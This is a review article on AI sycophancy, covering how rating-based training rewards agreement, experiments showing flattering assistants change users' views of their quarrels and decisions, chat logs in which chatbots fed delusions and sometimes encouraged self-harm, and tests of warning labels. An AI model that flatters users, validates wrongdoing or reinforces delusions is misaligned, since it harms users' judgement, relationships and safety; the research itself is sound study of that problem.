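# Default behaviour of AI assistants versus advice to users to be more skeptical

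## Agreeable assistants and two ways to respond

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They tend to agree with and flatter their users more than the facts or fair judgement warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. There are two broad ways to reduce the resulting harm. A company can change how its assistant behaves towards everybody, including people who never change a setting. Alternatively, companies, schools and governments can tell users about the tendency and teach them to allow for it. Public health has a similar long-running debate about whether to change food products or advise people on what to eat.

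Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. When they replied that they didn't think that was right, GPT-4 apologised, thanked them and changed its answer to India.

Anyone can look up the right answer here, but often there is none to look up. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, quote someone who has been pretending to a girlfriend of two years to be broke and unemployed, and who asks whether this is wrong. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, absolved the writer and attributed the pretence to a genuine desire to understand the relationship apart from money. It was validating the writer's conduct rather than conceding a fact. Lenient views about honesty could also explain that answer, so the researchers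 took quarrels in which readers of an online forum had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's side. Across eleven models, the newest of them GPT-5, the assistant told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases. Siding with whoever is asking would produce that pattern, but lenient views would not.

Agreeing with users is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement. An assistant agrees inappropriately when it goes along with what users assert, want or believe about themselves but should have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground.

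Other researchers define sycophancy differently. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers dealt with assistants openly giving way on checkable claims, and only one dealt with unspoken deference to the user's abilities. The team also surveyed 106 experts, who rated 24 behaviours as more or less sycophantic. Although 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, their individual ratings agreed poorly, scoring 0.18 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's ranking can also depend on the behaviour tested. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual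 rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Some American bills avoid listing behaviours, and California's SB 1119 defines excessive sycophancy by its likely result, that it will "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A report that a new model is less sycophantic, or that a warning protected people from sycophancy, means little unless the reader knows which behaviour was measured.

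### How training on ratings produces it

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then show people pairs of replies and ask which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any reply by how much raters would like it, and the developers train the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to prefer replies that share the user's view, the reward model gives those replies higher scores and the assistant learns to agree more often. Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's published rating datasets. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though they also favoured truthful replies.

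Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the last step of training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with the mistake becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a larger average multiplier than correcting ones. For example, if a model agrees with a mistake 20 per cent of the time and agreeing replies all score one point more than correcting ones, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate to about 40 per cent. A model that started at 1 per cent would end below 3 per cent, so a low starting rate gives some protection.

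Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger batches raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

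Human raters' preference for agreeable replies is weaker than early accounts suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 examples from three collections of human ratings. In two of them, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third the gap was 1.5 points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. These results are consistent with the mathematics, because training can amplify flattery even if raters favour it only on some kinds of question. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own prompts, the gap reached 23 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy grows when the person who asks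 is also the person who rates. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that April, names thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the update's reward signals and acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Agreeableness can come not only from human raters but also from AI judges, which developers increasingly use with a written marking scheme. The Meta researchers had Claude Opus write schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and one scheme rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, against 36.9 per cent for versions trained on the opposite schemes. The effect is modest, and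 the team had picked values likely to show one. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem.

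### Changing the assistant and changing the user

A company that wants to change the assistant can retrain it, rewrite its instructions, or offer settings with well-chosen defaults. Measures aimed at users include warning labels in the chat window, public campaigns, school lessons and tips on phrasing questions. One tip is to describe a personal quarrel in the third person, as if it were somebody else's. Cheng and colleagues tried this rewording along with several other remedies and got mixed results.

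Much of the vocabulary for comparing such measures comes from behavioural science. Choice architecture is the way someone arranges and presents options, such as their order on a list or their height on a shelf. A default is what a person gets by choosing nothing. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people while leaving every option open. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. The standard definition comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), and *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) quotes its further condition that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid".

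A boost gives people a skill they can use themselves. One example is teaching people to judge an unfamiliar website as professional fact-checkers do, by searching for what others say about it. The review *Citizens Versus the Internet* points out that boosts are necessarily transparent because they need the person's active cooperation. For the same reason, they don't help someone who ignores the lesson.

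The distinction between nudging and boosting doesn't exactly match the distinction between changing the assistant and changing the user. Herzog and Hertwig, following Sunstein, class warnings, reminders and disclosures as "educative nudges". A warning that an assistant may wrongly agree with users is therefore a nudge, while a lesson in how to test its answers is a boost. People can also nudge themselves by changing their settings, for example by adding a standing request for criticism to an assistant's preferences, which requires both the skill to do so and a setting that allows it.

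The case for building skills is partly moral. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, object that nudging treats people as deficient reasoners and can influence them without their knowledge. They add that measures which bypass people's agency may wear off or backfire. The concern about secrecy applies to assistants too, because a company can change an assistant's manner without telling anyone. The charge of exploiting human weakness applies less well, because a developer who trains an assistant to stop endorsing errors is fixing the product, and the fix does not depend on the user's inertia.

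### Three things called a default

Default behaviour is how an assistant responds when the user hasn't changed any settings or given special instructions. People use "default" for three different things that shape this behaviour.

One response is to change the agreeable behaviour that training has built into the model, which only the developer can do. A user can ask for bluntness in a given conversation, but has to know there is a reason to ask, and how well the request works has to be tested.

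A company can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions that it places before every conversation and that users ordinarily don't see. This is much quicker than changing the model. When OpenAI dealt with its April 2025 update, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier model.

The last of the three is a switch, such as a tone menu that starts on "friendly" and can be set to "candid". Only this one is a nudge in the strict sense, because the user can see it and easily undo it. Research on defaults in pensions or organ donation concerns choices of this kind, where a person could have ticked a different box. It is directly relevant to how many users would keep a candid default, but not to how much retraining an assistant would help.

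Trained behaviour is closer to a food's recipe. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (Adams, Mytton and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of bread. When manufacturers put less salt in it, people eat less salt without reading or deciding anything. The paper calls such measures "low-agency" because people need to use little of their own time, knowledge or willpower to benefit. A system prompt works in much the same way for the user, although the company can rewrite it overnight.

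Their comparison of two ways to get folic acid to women trying to conceive shows why the distinction matters. A leaflet helps only a woman who sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplements and takes them. If a fifth of the women dropped out at each step, their purely illustrative figure, about a third would be left. Folic acid in flour reaches nearly everyone who keeps eating bread. A warning about sycophancy also works only if the user notices it, believes it, remembers it when the assistant says something pleasant, and then discounts the answer by about the right amount.

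However, the comparison with flour is imperfect, because a single dose of folic acid can serve a whole population, while the right amount of agreement varies with the question and the person asking it. Reassurance may help one user and mislead another, as Cheng and colleagues note, and an assistant can also err by disputing a correct claim. A badly chosen default would reach as many users as a good one.

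### Effect, cost and legitimacy

The choice between the two responses depends on how their effects compare, what drawbacks they have and who has the right to impose them. Researchers often report an effect as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The g version includes a correction for small samples. If warned users average 52 points on a test of judgement and unwarned users average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.2. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the warned users do better than the average unwarned user.

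That difference is small for any one person, but population-level harm is counted over all users, so reach matters as much as strength. A lesson with an effect of 0.5 that reaches one user in ten shifts the population's average by 0.05, half as much as a change to the assistant with an effect of 0.1 that reaches everyone. What the scores measure also matters, since the reported harms include overconfidence, poorer work and, in a 2026 study in *Science* by several of the ELEPHANT researchers, weaker prosocial intentions and greater dependence on the assistant.

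Retraining assistants takes work from developers, while teaching users takes classroom time, and users then have to stay skeptical in every conversation. Retraining can also remove warmth that users had good reason to want. Ye and colleagues warn that suppressing emotional responsiveness across the board would remove legitimate behaviour along with the flattery.

Setting an assistant's default behaviour raises a question of legitimacy, because the company decides for millions of people what counts as fair judgement, whether it makes the assistant blunter or leaves it flattering. Educating users leaves more of the decision to them, but it can also shift responsibility for a product's fault onto them, a risk that Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge in their own approach.

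The two responses can be combined. Adams and colleagues suggest that a well-publicised fortification of flour might lead more women to read the leaflets, and a company that explained publicly why it had made its assistant less agreeable might teach some users what to look out for. But users who have learned to distrust an assistant's praise might keep discounting it after it becomes honest.

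## What agreeable assistants do to the people who use them

Sycophancy needs a remedy only if it affects people's judgment. Several teams have therefore measured what people believe, intend and choose after talking to a more or less agreeable assistant. They disagree about how much harm sycophancy does, partly because they compared the agreeable assistant with different alternatives.

### Advice about quarrels and relationships

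The best-known evidence concerns personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often eleven models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. For 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51 per cent of the time on average. When the models took a clear position on plainly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, they approved 47 per cent of the time.

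The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live assistant for eight turns. Those who talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger shifts, of 1.5 to 2 points in feeling right and 1 to 1.5 points in willingness to make amends. When participants wrote messages to the other person, half of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism.

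Participants rated the affirming assistant's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and in one of the experiments those who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but the AI label did not reduce the reply's effect on their judgement. In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of their influence.

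The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the affirming assistant with a disapproving one. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The 1.04-point difference is therefore between approval and criticism, and some of it may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The experiments also had no group that thought about the quarrel without an assistant.

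*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, used a neutral comparison. GPT-4o replied without instructions to take sides, and a second pass of the model removed any remaining validation. In a test where 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict, the flattering assistant did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the earlier difference.

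The research mainly examined how flattery from an AI assistant changes people's view of their friends and family. In the first study, 228 people rated what kinds of support they wanted when seeking advice. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). A second study, with 391 people, found that a flattering assistant nevertheless supplied more of both than a neutral one (d = 0.54 and 0.73), although people did not find its information any more useful. In the third study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18), and more of them felt they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26).

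The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support could do harm. By the end, people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to their friends and family. The remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70 (d = 0.20). The likely reason is that they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the assistant, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Once the researchers allowed for that difference, the effect on satisfaction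 was no longer statistically significant.

Of the four primary outcomes the team had named in advance, only the inclination to seek advice from the AI shifted. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering assistant felt no less understood by other people, showed no less intellectual humility and were no more likely to rate themselves above average. They also spent as much time with others and had similar emotional well-being. The drop in social satisfaction was a secondary, exploratory finding, so it needs to be replicated before it is given much weight.

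The trial therefore provides little evidence that a few weeks of flattery make people conceited or isolated, but it does show a modest shift in where people turn for advice. The flattering assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other assistants' advice, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high prior trust in AI, so there was no obvious vulnerable group to warn.

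### Finding things out and making decisions

An assistant can mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already think, even if it never praises them or says anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this would mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from the examples but wrongly assumes they are a fair sample.

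Suppose someone has to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They think "even numbers" and "even numbers rising by two" are equally likely and mention the second to an assistant, which replies with 8-10-12. If a triple like that is ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one, the odds on the narrow rule go from 1:1 to 10:1, and a second such example takes them to 100:1. But the assistant picked the examples to fit the guess, so it would have offered them whichever rule was true.

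In the mathematical version, an unbiased source draws each example d from the true process, while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), where h* is the user's current guess. In both cases, the user applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. With the unbiased source, the user's beliefs gradually settle on the truth. With the sycophantic source, if users pick guesses in proportion to how plausible each one seems to them, the average probability they give to any hypothesis doesn't change, so as a group they learn nothing, even though each person becomes more confident in their own guess.

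Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had three rounds with GPT-5.1 to find the rule behind 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. Among people whose assistant had no instructions about which examples to give, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. Results were similar when the assistant had instructions to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4 per cent finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. When the assistant instead gave random triples of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points, presumably because many people saw their guesses contradicted. When it had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattering tone.

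The task favours this result because the obvious first guess is too narrow, which is when confirming examples mislead most. It was also abstract and took most people about five minutes. More people dropped out of the random-triples group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed. The experiment shows that an ordinary assistant can fail to provide evidence that would have corrected people. Because nobody worked on the problem alone, it doesn't show that they would have done better without the assistant.

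The strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable assistants distort judgement comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included people who had no assistant. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest or what someone's tax bill would be. Most of the decisions had money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or one instructed to be more sycophantic. If flattery entrenches people's views, those who initially lean in opposite directions should end up further apart.

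The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides' final choices by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without a chat. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, though only ten were significant even by a lenient standard. Only one decision, on how much to pay for coffee, showed a comparably clear divergence. People also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on decisions with a correct answer.

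Few experts expected this result. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent predicted that the assistant would drive people apart. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before they answered, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent, and the convergence almost vanished, leaving people's choices about as far apart as those of people who had no assistant. Flattery does seem to push people towards their starting views, but with an ordinary assistant the useful information outweighed that effect.

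Convergence is not always an improvement, because some decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer, and two people whose choices move closer together may both be deferring to the assistant. Only the decisions with right answers show that judgement improved, but people became more confident in the others too. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect an assistant to be biased in their favour and allow for that bias. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as this explanation predicts, but regular users may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

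### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Suppose someone would rate themselves 4 out of 7 for being in the right without talking to an assistant, 4.3 after talking to a flattering one and 3.3 after talking to a critical one. An experiment with only the two assistants would find a one-point difference, although flattery accounts for just 0.3 of it. Including a group without an assistant makes it possible to separate the effects of flattery and criticism, which Cheng and colleagues cannot do.

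In the user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed topics with an ordinary assistant or with one given a more objective, more flattering or much more flattering persona. Participants became less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary assistant. They also trusted the objective assistant less and found it less respectful.

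Special instructions matter as well. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models had no effect on attitudes, while versions explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. The flattering assistant in the three-week trial also had special instructions. This explanation works less well for the experiment on real conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and about three quarters were less sycophantic than their ordinary assistant, so they had not picked unusually honest models.

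The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts, people's choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. An assistant can offer facts about tax and investment that the user may not know, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel. If it also leaves out the other person's perspective, little remains to offset the flattery.

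This cannot be a simple divide between moral and economic questions, because Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in decisions with and without a moral side. But splitting three dollars with a stranger involves much less pride and loyalty than a dispute with a partner. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, as in politics or personal conflicts. An experiment that compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant in real quarrels would test this directly.

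### Delusions and other severe cases

Average effects can hide rare cases of severe harm, which experimenters cannot ethically try to cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

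The researchers used another AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5 per cent gave the user or the conversation grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The users sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent.

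These logs show in detail how a chatbot can build on a delusion, but not how often it happens, because many of the participants came from a support group and some had already appeared in news stories. The 70 per cent figure also uses a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes replies that merely summarise what the user has said. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether that rate is unusual. Conversations lasted longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient, but the claim may not be the cause, since chatbots may make such claims more often to people who are already deeply absorbed.

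In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 (0.013 per cent) whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and in three it appeared to have triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people in the early stages of the illness may be especially vulnerable.

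The true number could be well above 28, because the search could find a patient only if a clinician had learned of the chatbot use and written it down. But a clinician's note does not prove that the chatbot was the cause. All but four of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians were probably more alert to the problem. A Danish review of psychiatrists' notes, which Moore and colleagues mention, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

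OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With a billion weekly users, the first figure would be 700,000 people a week. Bergson and colleagues regard the first figure as broadly in line with their own, but the two count different things. OpenAI's covers anyone who shows signs in a given week, whatever the cause, including many people who would have been ill without a chatbot.

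OpenAI also warns that its figures may change substantially and include false positives, which are a serious problem when a condition is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in crisis. A detector that catches that person but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about eleven people, ten of whom are not in crisis.

The chatbot's role is hard to isolate in individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drug use had brought on the episode, and the paper treats the chatbot as one factor among several. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis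 or make it worse. Reinforcement is plausible, and the chat logs clearly show it, but there is no way to know how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot, or with none.

### Established and extrapolated harms

Comparing an agreeable assistant with a critical one is useful for a company choosing its assistant's default behaviour, because the company is deciding how agreeable to make it. The comparison is a poor way to find out whether people would be better off without AI advice. The experiments mostly agree that a more agreeable assistant leaves people surer of their own side in a quarrel and less willing to make amends, and that it can cancel much of the benefit of asking for advice on a decision. The direction of these effects is well established, at least for Americans over the short term.

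It is less certain how much people would gain if an ordinary assistant became less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only an increase in sycophancy, so a matching benefit from a decrease is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how people responded to opposing arguments. The evidence supports lasting damage to relationships less directly. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions just after a conversation, and some of those people may have made up with the other person later. The three-week trial cannot show whether its small effects would grow, level off or fade over the following year. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but that depends on whether the effects last.

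The records of severe cases justify concern and further monitoring, but they are not enough to estimate how many people chatbots have made ill. The broadest claim, that ordinary assistants leave the typical user with worse judgement than no assistant would, has the least support. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this claim across thirty decisions and found no sign of the effect. Where there was a right answer, people got closer to it with the assistant's help.

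## Experiments that warned or taught users

A warning about sycophancy works only if users notice it, believe it, apply it to their own conversation and reach a better conclusion. Researchers have tested labels, short texts, videos and a school workshop. People noticed and believed the labels about flattery, but the labels had little measurable effect on their conclusions. Warnings about deliberate political persuasion have worked much better.

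### Noticing

Warnings matter more if people can't spot flattery unaided. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas about the fault, and the other corrected them. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47 per cent of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3 per cent with the other, and their programs ended up worse with the agreeable one. Yet 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference, and on average the students rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Having used both chatbots, they had a better chance to compare than most users get. But novices in a technical subject are badly placed to tell good advice from bad, and flattery about a personal quarrel may be easier to spot.

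Users who notice an AI assistant's flattery don't necessarily want less of it. In the online discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9 per cent expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users complained that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others valued the validation and compared it to established psychotherapy techniques.

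People notice AI labels but may learn nothing new from them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, and 97.8 per cent of them remembered the label. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no label. The researchers could rule out a labelling effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of people knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one.

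### Believing

A label that describes a chatbot's specific fault gives people more information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real quarrel from their own life for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such agreement has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

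The table gives each group's difference from the unlabelled group as an effect size (d). Minus signs mean lower scores.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
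| Intention to use it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The AI label again had no measurable effect. People did believe the two explicit labels, at least to some extent, since they trusted the chatbot less and saw it as less objective. The label that mentioned harm also lowered their opinion of the quality of its replies (d = −0.14).

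The drop in intention to return counts in favour of labels, because someone who consults a flattering assistant less often will hear less flattery, even if each conversation affects them as much as before. But the effect is small, and the researchers measured intentions straight after the chat. Nobody has followed people who saw such labels to find out whether they use the assistant less.

### Applying the warning to oneself

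The last two rows of the table show whether people allowed for the flattery when judging their own quarrel. None of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence supports. The team had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered. For feeling in the right, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two explicit labels include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the labels could have had a benefit just above that threshold. The estimated reductions, 0.08 and 0.09, are also not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, so the labels may have slightly affected both. The result for repair is firmer, at least for the label that mentioned harm, where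 the interval excludes any improvement larger than 0.09.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may believe a warning and still not use it because flattery works partly through feelings. None of the labels made people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and those feelings may be what persuades them. They cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), a study of flattery between people, which found that flattery can influence people who recognise it as insincere. Another possible explanation is the third-person effect, people's tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Someone may agree that chatbots flatter people but still think the one they are using is right about their sister.

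People can also be influenced by advice they already distrust. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted AI-written summaries less than reviews written by users, and they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries often influenced them, even when they had marked a summary as unhelpful. More skepticism would do little for such people, because they were already skeptical but didn't realise that the summary had shaped their judgement. The paper suggests showing users afterwards which source had influenced them.

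A well-timed warning may work without this kind of self-knowledge. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from a manipulative chatbot. Alerts during the conversation made people less likely to go along with the chatbot, but no more likely to flag the manipulation or to say later that they had been aware of it. The other measures, including warnings given in advance, did not detectably raise awareness either. Similar alerts for flattery would require a way to detect it as it happens. A company with a reliable detector could instead correct the reply before the user saw it, though an alert leaves more of the decision to the user.

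### Warnings that reduced persuasion

The best evidence for warnings comes from experiments in which a chatbot tried to change people's political views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two such experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a short text explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively.

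The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent), an average of the percentage reductions across topics and persuasion styles. On a 100-point scale, attitudes shifted by an average of 8.42 points without a warning, and the warning reduced the shift by an average of 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction nearer a quarter. The two results differ because the calculations weight the estimates differently. Either way, a few sentences of text had a substantial effect. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. People's overall trust in AI hardly changed, so the warning didn't simply put them off AI.

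Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment included a stronger disclosure as well. One group saw the "AI-generated" label together with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would promote and told it to persuade with facts and hide this aim. Attitudes in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups (d = 0.25). People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so the smaller shift wasn't due to cutting the conversation short. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, however, that repeated exposure might weaken the effect.

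Fact-checkers' warning labels reduce people's belief in false content and their willingness to share it, according to research by Martel and Rand (2024) that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. These labels mark a particular claim as false, whereas the sycophancy banner warned only that the chatbot might be wrongly agreeing, so users had to work out when.

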